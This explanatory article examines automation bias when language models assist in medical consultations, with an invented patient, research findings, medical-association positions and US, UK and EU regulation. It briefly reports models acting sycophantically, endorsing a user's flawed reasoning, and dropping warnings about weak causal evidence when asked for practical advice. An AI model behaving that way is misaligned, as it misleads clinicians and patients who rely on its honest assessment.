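# Keeping language models to supporting roles in medical consultations, and the risk of automation bias

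## What are automation bias and a supporting role in a consultation?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, traces the idea from aviation research to studies of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient. The concern now extends to ordinary medical consultations because of language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to answer in everyday language. People use some of these models through conversation, in the form of chatbots.

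A language model has a supporting (or auxiliary) role when it prepares, drafts or suggests something, while a clinician makes the clinical decision and is responsible for it. Many doctors, professional bodies and lawmakers want to limit models to such roles. This protects patients only if clinicians notice when the model is wrong, and automation bias is a reason to doubt that they always will.

### From home to clinic

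Helen, an invented patient, is 61, takes tablets for high blood pressure and has lately become short of breath on the stairs. A language model can be used at five points in her care.

Helen first describes her symptoms to a chatbot at home. It lists some possible causes, including asthma, and advises her to see a doctor within the week. No clinician sees the conversation. After she books, the practice sends her a link to a second chatbot, which asks about her symptoms, past illnesses and medicines, then sends the doctor a summary. During the visit, an ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, lets the doctor look at Helen instead of a screen. The doctor may also type the findings into a decision-support tool and ask for a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. A week later, Helen writes to ask whether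 she can keep taking ibuprofen for her knee, and a model drafts a reply for the doctor to edit and send.

Some supporting roles are already everyday practice. The Medical Republic's *AI can do much to improve primary care, if you're careful* describes AI scribes spreading through Australian general practice and GPs using ChatGPT to pull information from guidelines. In 2024, one in five UK GPs reported using generative AI in clinical practice, according to Scimex's *AI in primary care*.

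A mistake at one stage can affect the next. Suppose the pre-visit chatbot never asks Helen about medicines she buys without a prescription, such as ibuprofen, which can cause fluid retention and make heart failure worse. The summary looks complete without them, so the doctor does not ask either. Or suppose the decision-support tool lists asthma first, and the doctor prescribes an inhaler even though Helen has swollen ankles, which should make the doctor consider her heart.

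### Two kinds of error, and complacency

The inhaler is an error of commission, in which the doctor acts on wrong advice. The overlooked ibuprofen is an error of omission, in which the doctor misses something because the machine did not flag it.

People can make commission errors even when they can see the correct information. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a nurse who took a drug from a hospital's automated dispensing cabinet. The doctor had ordered Dilantin, which prevents seizures, but the cabinet's screen showed diltiazem, a heart drug. The nurse noticed that the screen didn't match the patient's medication record, but followed the screen. Staff discovered the mistake the next morning, when the patient had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

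As an example of omission, Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to routine screening. But the drop suggests that readers can take the absence of a prompt as reassurance.

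Complacency is a related problem in which people don't monitor a machine enough, usually because it has worked well so far. A complacent user has stopped watching, whereas a user with automation bias may be looking at the output, as the nurse was, and give it too much weight. Researchers mostly studied the two separately until Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

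According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A consultation fits that description fairly well, since the doctor has to listen, examine, type and watch the time. They found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias, which also affected team decisions.

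### How often it happens, and to whom

The standard review for healthcare, *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), selected 74 of 13,821 papers from several fields. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), includes a longer version of the review and pools four healthcare experiments, three on reading electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) and one on nurses checking drug orders. Wrong computer output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Participants made wrong decisions on 231 of 427 occasions with the faulty output and on 172 of 407 without it, so the tasks were hard even for people working unaided.

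A cleaner sign of automation bias is the negative consultation, Goddard's term for when someone has the right answer, consults the system and switches to a wrong one. This measure excludes people who would have been wrong anyway. In four studies, negative consultations made up 6% to 11% of cases, though none of the four had a control group for this outcome. The tools also helped clinicians considerably. In one of the studies, their share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50% after they used the system, even though they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 7% of cases. All of these systems predate language models, so the percentages are a baseline and cannot predict the rate for language models.

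Goddard identifies trust as possibly the strongest driver of automation bias. People seem to weigh their trust in the system against their confidence in themselves, and in one of the reviewed experiments physicians accepted advice more readily when they were unsure of their own diagnosis. Trust becomes harmful when it exceeds the system's actual reliability. Good systems encourage this excess trust, and several studies found more complacency errors when the automation was highly but not perfectly reliable. Liliana Laranjo, a digital health researcher at the University of Sydney, told The Medical Republic that clinicians check the work of current AI tools less closely when the tools perform well most of the time.

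Most of the findings suggest that complex tasks, heavy workloads and time pressure use up mental capacity, and that people then rely on the machine. The thesis includes at least one exception, an experiment in which harder cases made participants inspect the data more carefully.

Experience has mixed effects. People new to a task were more likely to follow wrong advice, but they also gained the most from decision support overall. Long familiarity with one system could make users monitor it less. The clearest figures come from a later experiment that Sánchez reviews, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were staged, and 12 of 40 were wrong, a far higher error rate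 than that of systems in clinical use. Still, the results are consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's view that experience helps but experts remain susceptible.

The two reviews differ slightly on training. Goddard and colleagues list training and making users accountable for their decisions among the measures that may reduce automation bias. But the underlying studies on training conflict, and the thesis concludes that training reduces complacency more clearly than it reduces automation bias.

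### Why fluent text persuades

Older decision support tools produced an alert, a score or a line of text on a printout, whereas a language model produces a well-written argument on almost any subject. This probably makes its wrong advice harder to resist, for several reasons.

One is fluency itself. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of patients and physicians who assessed generative AI for managing type 2 diabetes, uses the term "fluency illusion" for mistaking well-formed language for well-grounded claims. One participant observed that an answer can sound professional and still lack "the context that makes an answer safe". When people talk to each other, hesitation and vagueness often reveal a weak answer. Language models also hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent statements that are false or have no basis in their sources. These often have the same tone as correct statements,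 so a reader without the relevant knowledge has little basis for telling them apart.

A reader can look for flaws in a model's explanation, and *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether this helps people judge the model's answers. The study had five groups of about 25 high-school graduates, who judged answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the correct answers and about 53% of the wrong ones. Those who also read an explanation arguing for the answer accepted 75% of the correct answers and about 58% of the wrong ones. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published figures. The increase for wrong answers is small for groups of this size, so the study's conclusion that explanations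 persuade without informing is a little stronger than its results support. The setting is more like a patient reading about an unfamiliar disease than a doctor at work.

Models can also drop their caveats when someone wants to act. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four leading mid-2026 models statistical findings too weak to show that one thing caused another. The models warned of this in 92% to 100% of trials when asked for academic scrutiny, but in 7% to 18% when asked for practical advice on the same findings. A one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationship brought the warning back in most cases, so the models were able to give it. The scenarios concerned companies adopting AI, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold in medicine, but most questions in a clinic are requests for practical advice.

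Models can also be sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with what the user already thinks. Okumura links this to training models on human ratings, since people tend to rate an answer more highly when it matches their expectations. In *Artificial intelligence in primary care*, a review in *The Lancet Primary Care*, Laranjo, Tudor Car and colleagues (2025) warn that models may endorse a user's reasoning even when it is flawed. If Helen's doctor types that this is probably asthma and asks for a view, the model may argue for asthma. The doctor may then count the reply as a second opinion, even though much of it came from the doctor's own question.

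Checking also takes a lot of effort. A radiologist can check a flagged spot on an image by looking at it, but Sánchez argues that checking a written diagnosis takes a clinician much the same reasoning as reaching one alone. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* adds that a coherent recommendation reduces the effort a clinician puts into forming an alternative interpretation.

It is unknown how much worse all this makes automation bias. Sánchez calls the idea plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. In one experiment in the same review, physicians given identical wrong advice did about equally badly whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. This suggests that the source of the advice may matter less than how it is presented. If so, a language model may be risky partly because it sounds like a confident colleague.

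### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Alert fatigue is the familiar clinical example of underreliance. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* describes how frequent, unspecific warnings from prescribing software wear down clinicians' trust. Clinicians who have learned to dismiss these warnings may also dismiss an important one.

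A doctor can easily avoid either error by committing the other. For example, a doctor who rejects everything a model produces will never follow its bad advice but will get no benefit from it. One of the older studies in Goddard's thesis gives a rough measure of this trade-off. After consulting a diagnostic system, physicians gained a correct diagnosis they had lacked in 12% of cases and lost one they had held in 6%. Refusing all advice would have prevented the losses but also the gains, which were twice as common. The ideal user would have kept the gains and avoided the losses, which requires telling good advice from bad in each case. Researchers call this calibrated or appropriate reliance, and *From model failure to system harm* treats it, under realistic workload and error rates, as the proper target for safety.

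Better models change this problem but don't remove it. As a model makes fewer errors, distrusting all of its output does patients more harm, while clinicians get fewer reminders that they need to check it.

### A scale of roles

How much harm either error can do depends on the model's role. Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *AI in primary care*, distinguish between structuring information that is already known, where they think models help, and generating new clinical interpretations, where they see more danger. They summarize this by saying that AI should be a secretary and not a physician. A slightly finer division gives four roles.

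| Role | What the model does | Example | Who makes the clinical decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clerical help | Records, sorts or rewords what people have already supplied | The scribe's draft of Helen's note | The clinician |
| Gathering information | Questions the patient, or looks things up in guidelines | The history before Helen's visit | The clinician |
| Suggestion | Proposes a diagnosis, a level of urgency or a treatment | The ranked list with asthma at the top; the draft reply about ibuprofen | The clinician, who can accept, change or reject the proposal |
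| Independent decision | Reaches a conclusion that takes effect without a clinician's review | Automated screening for diabetic eye disease | The system |

The first three are supporting roles. The example of the fourth is an image-reading system, not a language model. Sánchez reports that in a trial of 900 people with diabetes, it detected 87.2% of those with the eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, with no specialist checking its readings at the point of care. The task was narrow and had a definite answer, unlike the question of why Helen is breathless.

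Helen's own chatbot doesn't fit the scale well. Formally, it only makes suggestions, but no clinician reviews them before she acts. If it had told her that the breathlessness could wait and she had stayed at home, its advice would have been decisive.

The lower boundaries are not sharp either. Writing a clerical summary involves choosing what to leave out, and Laranjo and colleagues warn in their review, according to Scimex, that scribes can lose important social or biographical details from the record and carry their own risk of automation bias. A suggestion becomes an independent decision in practice if the doctor signs it without reading it. *From model failure to system harm* cites recent work on what a clinician needs for real oversight: enough knowledge to judge the output, enough mental room to think about it, the authority to decide, and a workable opportunity to step in.

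## Who wants language models kept to supporting roles, and why?

Researchers, practicing doctors and medical associations have proposed limits on what language models may do in a consultation. Almost all accept the use of models for clerical work. They disagree about whether a model should suggest diagnoses or talk to patients first, and about how long the limits should last.

### Proposals from researchers and doctors

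Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025), in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, make the most detailed proposal. They borrow the idea of harm reduction from public health, where it means making a risky behavior safer instead of trying to stop it, as needle exchanges do for people who inject drugs. They think a ban on language models would fail and push people to use them in secret. They recommend anonymous surveys in which hospital staff can describe uses that break the rules.

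Their framework sorts hypothetical cases into uses to copy, uses that could cause harm and uses to avoid. A doctor may let a model draft a referral letter, then correct and sign it. Asking a model whether two drugs interact could cause harm, because the doctor may then skip the proper database. Under the framework, hospitals should treat autonomous diagnosis and treatment planning as high-risk or prohibited. Patients can safely use a chatbot to prepare questions for a visit, but should not use one in place of a pharmacist.

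The model often does much the same thing in a good case as in a bad one. In one bad case, a rushed resident skims a discharge summary drafted by a model and misses that it lists a discontinued drug as current. In the good case of the referral letter, the model also writes a draft, but the doctor reads it closely. The framework therefore relies on careful checking, which automation bias weakens.

Ferreira, Menezes and colleagues, in *Medicine Beyond Machines*, a 2025 viewpoint from Brazil, want models to serve as a "cognitive stethoscope" that sharpens a doctor's reasoning without replacing it. They welcome suggested diagnoses, within limits that concern when doctors use a model more than what they use it for. They say doctors should observe the patient before consulting a model, keep parts of the consultation free of AI, and justify any suggestion they accept. They also want human judgment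 to override the model in emergencies and unfamiliar situations.

Payne and colleagues are stricter. They prefer that models organize known information, and they oppose unsupervised chatbots as a patient's first point of contact until researchers have done far more work on how people and models communicate. They wrote for general practitioners, but this is their own view, not the policy of a GP college.

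Laranjo and colleagues emphasize testing more than dividing up tasks. They found that most studies of AI in primary care were simulations, and they recommend real-world monitoring, regulation that keeps pace with the technology, and better education for clinicians and the public. These recommendations don't rule out any particular task. Laranjo told The Medical Republic that she sees promise in an AI coach on patients' phones that regularly collects information for their clinicians.

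### What the professional bodies want

The World Medical Association sets the broadest rule in its *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025). Its "physician-in-the-loop" principle requires a licensed physician to review all AI outputs, and keep final authority over them, before they affect a patient's care. But the association also accepts that AI may work independently in "specific, well-defined tasks" under human accountability. This conflicts with the principle, because no physician reviews an independent system's outputs before they are used. The association does not name the tasks, so the size of the exception is unclear.

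In June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies that treat AI as "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that delegates also told the association to lobby for rules on autonomous and semiautonomous tools, including those that diagnose, prescribe or manage care. Such tools would have to work at the treating physician's direction and come with auditable evidence of safety and efficacy. Pierce traces this demand in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* to the Texas Medical Association, which opposes any use of AI as an independent diagnostic or prescriptive tool. The AMA also says in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* that, under another new policy, AI cannot hold a physician's license.

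The AMA's position may be shifting slightly. In October 2026 it published a framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework includes four questions to guide liability and licensure. If a system can earn clinical authority, the AMA is not ruling it out forever, which leaves more room than its June wording did.

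The World Health Organization (WHO) also wants doctors to stay in control. Across its guidance, WHO holds that health professionals must keep meaningful oversight of clinical decisions that AI supports, according to BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health*. That guidance includes *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), which covers large multi-modal models, such as language models that can handle images. A more specific list of uses, which Pujari (2026) posted on a WHO website, allows AI to help professionals diagnose disease and recommend treatment, and chatbots to assist in telemedicine. It does not allow AI to replace doctors in telemedicine "without proper oversight". The list appears to be for WHO's own staff and is not formal advice to governments.

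| Who | Accepts most readily | Accepts under a clinician's control | Opposes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moëll and Sand Aronsson | Administrative writing; patients preparing questions for a visit | Referral letters, literature summaries, brainstorming by experts | Autonomous diagnosis and treatment planning |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Administrative tasks | Suggested diagnoses, after the doctor's own assessment | Accepting a model's recommendations uncritically |
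| Payne and colleagues | Transcription, summaries and letters | Patient-facing use, after careful design and testing | Unsupervised first contact with patients, for now |
| World Medical Association | Independent work on well-defined tasks, which it does not name | All outputs that shape a patient's care | Moving final responsibility for diagnosis or treatment away from physicians |
| AMA | Notes drafted by AI, with training recommended first | Tools for diagnosis, prescribing and care management | AI as an autonomous decision-maker |

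### Which arguments survive better models?

The most familiar argument for these limits is that models make mistakes. Moëll and Sand Aronsson cite hallucination rates of about 1% to 2% for tightly constrained note-taking and above 60% for open-ended clinical cases. They scored the harm by the riskier setting where studies disagreed, so 60% is not a typical rate. This argument weakens as models improve, because the fair comparison is with doctors, who also make mistakes. Both 2025 papers add that models only predict likely words and do not truly reason. That is a weak basis for a lasting limit, since patients' safety depends on how often the answers are right, not on how the model produces them. Moëll and Sand Aronsson also note that newer reasoning models resolve some of these problems.

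They also raise a problem that better models won't solve. People who use a model through a chat window often can't tell which version they have, and an update to its hidden instructions can make the model worse, as when one made a model excessively sycophantic. A hospital that tests a model may be using a different one a few months later.

Another argument is that a model cannot examine the patient. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a doctor starts gathering information before the patient speaks, from how she enters the room and how she sits. A doctor might notice Helen's swollen ankles this way, but a model can't use a sign that nobody reports to it, however well it reasons. Cameras, home sensors or a nurse who enters the findings could partly fill the gap. Proponents also usually conclude more than the argument supports. It shows that someone has to examine Helen, but not that the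 same person has to make the diagnosis. The argument has little force when the doctor would also be working from text alone, as with many routine repeat prescriptions.

Accountability is a stronger argument. The World Medical Association holds that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment must always lie with the physician. However rare errors become, someone must still be accountable to a patient who is injured by one. But a hospital or a company could also accept liability, and the association wants developers and health organizations to share it in proportion to their roles. If doctors alone were liable, one who signs hundreds of outputs a day could be blamed for errors they had no realistic chance of catching.

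Making companies liable is not simple either. Health Data Management's *Doctors disagree on whether AI's time savings will reach patients* (2026) covers a November panel at HLTH, a health technology conference in Las Vegas, where three physicians discussed payment, accountability and how tightly to control AI as medical risk increases. Carolyn Jasik of Verily Health questioned whether a single AI service could fairly be held accountable for a whole clinical outcome when many organizations contribute to a patient's care. She preferred paying for the service delivered, and suggested that a subscription combined with monitoring and accountability might suit an autonomous agent.

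Many of the proposals already tie control to risk. Moëll and Sand Aronsson want hospitals to sort uses by risk, and the World Medical Association expects more explanation from systems that have more autonomy or affect more serious decisions. This is sensible, but it requires knowing the risk in advance. Helen's breathlessness is low-risk if she has mild asthma and high-risk if her heart is failing, and nobody knows which she has when she first types her symptoms.

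The argument from the doctor-patient relationship also doesn't depend on how accurate models become. Philip Bernard, who chairs the Texas Medical Association's committee on health information technology, told Pierce that replacing physicians' decisions with autonomous agents would break down that relationship. A patient may reasonably want someone who knows her to explain a serious diagnosis, even if a machine reached it first.

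Keeping models in supporting roles does not guarantee her that conversation, though. At HLTH, Jasik predicted that AI would bring doctors closer to their patients by reducing paperwork. Haider Warraich, a cardiologist and program manager at the US health research agency ARPA-H, asked, "What is the incentive for that?" Jasik agreed that the payment system was the problem and expected a two-tier system in which some patients pay for extra time. The Medical Republic also reports that in trials, AI scribes did not necessarily save GPs time overall, though GPs still liked using them.

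The last argument is that clinicians must keep their skills. The World Medical Association wants doctors to be able to work when AI is unavailable or unreliable, and recommends simulation-based refreshers and written procedures for such failures. Better models make this concern more serious, because doctors who rely on them get less practice. But confining models to suggestions doesn't solve the problem, because a doctor who routinely accepts good suggestions also gets little practice. Ferreira and colleagues propose a more direct remedy by requiring trainees to solve some problems without AI.

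### The case for letting models act alone

*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) describes an August 2026 opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA* by Zeke Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, and others. They argue that generative AI rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering patient information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They expect superior autonomous AI to be ready for some medical workflows, and maybe many, by 2030. They also argue that keeping a human in the loop may lead to worse outcomes.

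A reviewing doctor corrects some of the model's errors but also overrules some of its correct answers, so review can add more errors than it removes when the model is rarely wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the doctor corrects half of the errors and wrongly overrules 2% of the correct answers. If the model is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, the review removes five errors and adds about two. If the model is wrong in only 2, the review removes one error and adds about two.

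More generally, review reduces the number of errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*, where *e* is the model's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the doctor catches, and *s* is the share of its correct answers that the doctor wrongly changes. With the invented numbers, review stops reducing the number of errors when the model's error rate falls below about 4%. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but review is still worthwhile if the doctor prevents one death and causes two unnecessary blood tests.

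The same reasoning supports dividing cases between models and doctors. Models would act alone on tasks where review adds more errors than it removes, and doctors would handle or review the rest. Some who want models kept to supporting roles hold similar views. The World Medical Association already makes an exception for well-defined tasks. Moëll and Sand Aronsson call human review "a sensible default", but they concede that checking may use up the time a model saves. They also expect autonomous systems to arrive eventually, so their disagreement with Emanuel is largely about timing.

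Limits on models can also deprive patients of help. Moëll and Sand Aronsson mention people who used a model to identify a disease that doctors had missed. In one case, 17 doctors had failed to diagnose a four-year-old with tethered cord syndrome, a spinal condition. As they acknowledge, these are anecdotes, which can't be used to estimate how often models mislead people. But when clinicians are scarce, the alternative to a model's advice may be a long wait or no advice.

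The AMA published its own framework that week with the Digital Medicine Society, arguing that doctors' core responsibilities remain stable as individual tasks change. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. This is one of the hardest cases for a machine, and it is little guide to routine ones. Whyte also told Owens that simply performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine. If he is right, his definition gives no reason to stop a machine from performing one. The AMA has a stronger argument for demanding auditable evidence, since readiness by 2030 is still a forecast.

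Both sides have interests in the outcome. Medical associations represent people whose work is at stake, and two of the three HLTH panelists work for companies that develop health technology.

### Two tasks on the boundary

Even people who agree that models should only support clinicians may disagree about what counts as support. Ranking possible diagnoses seems to count, because the doctor formally decides and can ignore the list, but the list can still change the decision. Moëll and Sand Aronsson describe one case to avoid, in which a junior doctor in a busy emergency department asks a model about a patient with unusual chest pain. The model ranks muscle pain and anxiety highest, so the doctor delays a blood test for heart damage and diagnoses a heart attack late. Ferreira and colleagues imagine a doctor who is inclined to diagnose gastritis until a model suggests mesenteric ischemia, a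 dangerous loss of blood supply to the gut. The doctor then orders a critical test, which may save the patient's life.

Doctors already use models this way. Super, Bawa and Asan (2026), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, interviewed 15 US and Dutch primary care doctors in early 2025 and found that help with differential diagnosis was a frequent use. All of them had experience with language models and a third had a significant IT role or specialist IT knowledge, so they may not be typical. One Dutch GP had no idea what was wrong with a very sick 60-year-old patient and had already decided to send her to the hospital. With her consent, he asked a model, which named a rare systemic disease, and he confirmed the diagnosis in his guidebook.

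The model stayed in a supporting role if that means only that the doctor has the final say, but not if the doctor must also do the diagnostic reasoning, because the GP supplied the findings and checked the idea but didn't come up with it. WHO's list would allow this use, but it would be suspect under the distinction that Payne and colleagues draw between organizing information and interpreting it. A strict ban would have denied the GP help when he needed it most.

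Telling a patient to wait is harder to classify. A clinician can correct the mistake if Helen's chatbot wrongly tells her to see a doctor today, but no clinician sees a message that wrongly tells her to wait. The World Medical Association's rule would require a physician to review that message before Helen acts on it. The AMA's condition, that a tool work at the treating physician's direction, is hard to apply because Helen has not yet contacted a physician about her breathlessness.

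Doctors may also get too favorable an impression of chatbots' medical advice. Warraich told the HLTH audience about two patients who said ChatGPT had prompted them to seek care for serious symptoms, one of whom had had a heart attack. Patients whom a chatbot wrongly reassures are less likely to come to his clinic and tell him about it.

Moëll and Sand Aronsson suggest that patients ask chatbots for explanations, not whether they have a particular disease. They also want prominent disclaimers. But if a chatbot explains to Helen that breathlessness on the stairs is often due to poor fitness, she may stay at home just as she would if it had told her to wait.

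Helen's practice could ask a nurse to approve every reassuring message from its chatbot, though this would use up much of the time the chatbot saves. Or her doctor could approve rules in advance, such as never telling a patient with high blood pressure and new breathlessness to wait. The doctor would then be responsible for the rules, but the chatbot would still apply them to Helen before any clinician knew she was ill.

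## What do laws and regulators allow a model to do?

To keep models in a supporting role, some lawmakers regulate the product, some restrict what a licensed professional may delegate to it, and some reserve certain tasks for humans. This choice largely determines who has to prevent mistakes.

### One product through the US test

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software for diagnosis or treatment. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software, which must meet four criteria. The FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on January 29, 2026, explains the criteria with dozens of examples. The criteria are legally binding, but the guidance is only the agency's current interpretation of them.

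Suppose Helen's doctor practices in the US and uses a tool built on a language model. The doctor types in Helen's symptoms, blood pressure and blood test results, and the tool returns a ranked list of possible causes.

A tool fails Criterion 1 if its purpose includes analyzing a medical image, or a signal or pattern such as an electrocardiogram tracing. Helen's doctor types in the findings, so the tool passes. It would still pass if the doctor pasted in a colleague's written report of Helen's electrocardiogram, but not if the tool analyzed the tracing itself. A single blood glucose result is acceptable, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor counts as a pattern.

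Criterion 2 requires the software to display, analyze or print medical information. Helen's symptoms and test results qualify. The tool's general medical knowledge is less certain to qualify, because the FDA expects such information to resemble published studies and clinical guidelines, which others have verified. A developer could probably show this resemblance for a tool that retrieves passages from current guidelines, but would find it harder for a model that answers from what it learned in training.

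The FDA's Criterion 3 requires the software to support a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it. A ranked list of possible diagnoses meets this criterion. If the tool named only heart failure, it would technically fail, because the FDA treats a specific diagnosis as a directive. But the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. Its examples include a diagnostic tool that gives a single answer when the alternatives are highly improbable.

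This leniency is new and fairly fragile. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* notes that the FDA has only chosen not to enforce the rule and could change its mind. The National Law Review adds that the agency has not explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. In Helen's case, someone would first have to establish that asthma was highly improbable, which is much of the work of diagnosing her.

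Criterion 4 comes closest to describing a supporting role. The software must enable the clinician to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. The FDA recommends that developers state who should use the tool and for which patients, list the information it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should also show what information is missing. For Helen, it could include a notice that nobody has entered her non-prescription medicines.

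A language model could easily fail this criterion. In one of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails because clinicians can't see exactly what information it considered, whether the developer tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced the result. A tool built on a general-purpose model may have the same gaps. The model can explain why it ranked asthma first, but that explanation may not reflect how it produced the ranking.

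If the tool meets all four criteria, its developer can sell it without FDA clearance. The exemption therefore relies on the clinician as the safeguard. The agency says some developers may need to test whether users can review the recommendations, but the criterion concerns what the software enables and does not require evidence that busy clinicians actually review them.

### Urgent decisions

The FDA describes automation bias in its guidance, including errors of both commission and omission. It says the bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the user has too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails Criterion 4.

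Under the single-recommendation policy, a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events can avoid device regulation, but one that predicts an event within the next 24 hours cannot. Helen's breathlessness has developed slowly, so her doctor's tool is probably unregulated. A version bought by an emergency department for sudden chest pain would be regulated as a device.

The FDA's January revision moved its discussion of automation bias and urgency from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4, according to Greenberg Traurig. Three weeks later, the agency deleted a leftover reference to urgency. The move has little practical effect on urgent tools, since a product that fails any one criterion is a device. But it improves the reasoning, because urgency is a problem when it leaves too little time to check a tool's output. Automation bias can also occur without an emergency, as the experiment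 with radiologists rating mammograms showed.

### Where Britain draws the line

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, also starts from a product's purpose. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (July 2026) applies this approach to scribes in Great Britain. A scribe is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarizes a consultation for the clinician to review. It can also draft a discharge letter, or suggest clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud, without counting as a device.

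The scribe becomes a device if its maker adds "generated insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments, or if it orders tests by itself. A disclaimer does not stop it from being a device if the maker makes medical claims in its sales material. In one pair of examples, two scribes do the same thing, but one is a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that a summary already involves judgments about what matters. The college also fears that regulators will treat similar products differently because they are marketed differently, and that clinicians and hospitals will bear more of the blame for errors. Helen's case supports the first objection. If she mentions ibuprofen and the scribe leaves it out, the note can mislead the next doctor even though the scribe never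 suggested a diagnosis.

The college is less convincing about what patients have lost. To join an NHS list, suppliers previously had to register their scribes as Class I devices, the lowest-risk class. Makers declare Class I status themselves, so registration brought a product under device law but did not mean that an outside body had checked its summaries. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a commission set up by the MHRA found that self-declaration left a limited understanding of many AI products' risks and benefits.

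NHS organizations still have duties when an AI scribe is not a medical device. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter signed by the MHRA's chief executive and a director of NHS England, makes users responsible for reviewing and approving the output before anyone relies on it for care. It also tells boards to consider the risk of automation bias, but does not specify how to measure that risk or how much time clinicians should have for checking.

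The commission wants a more flexible system. Its September recommendations, described in the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), include staged authorization, in which a new model works under close supervision before it gets fuller approval. The commission also recommends stronger enforcement powers and continuous monitoring, which would help with the problem Moëll and Sand Aronsson raised, that a model can change after a hospital has tested it. These are still proposals, and the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) leaves the government's response to a separate document.

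### Europe's duty of awareness

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the British guidance by naming automation bias in legislation. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that a separate article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with enough competence, training, authority and support.

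Making doctors aware of automation bias may not help much. Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions did not prevent it, so a developer could warn doctors without changing what they do. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that, by focusing on developers, the law does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A hospital decides how many patients a doctor sees in a morning, for example, and the developer can't change that. The paper also predicts that the duty will be hard to enforce. When a doctor accepts wrong advice, the mistake alone does not show whether she knew about the bias.

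The European Union's duties for high-risk AI systems do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed them. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to those embedded in products. The later date generally applies to AI medical devices, because they become high-risk through product law.

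*AI Act deal lands* (2026), from the trade association MedTech Europe, shows that manufacturers wanted to meet the AI requirements through existing device law alone. They did not get this exemption, although some industrial AI did. Device law still applies, but a European hospital buying a diagnostic tool today can't yet rely on Article 14 of the AI Act.

### Reserving tasks for people

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025, lets licensed therapists use AI for scheduling, billing, records and similar support. They must keep full responsibility for the output, and they need a client's written consent before using AI with a recorded or transcribed session. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect emotions. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

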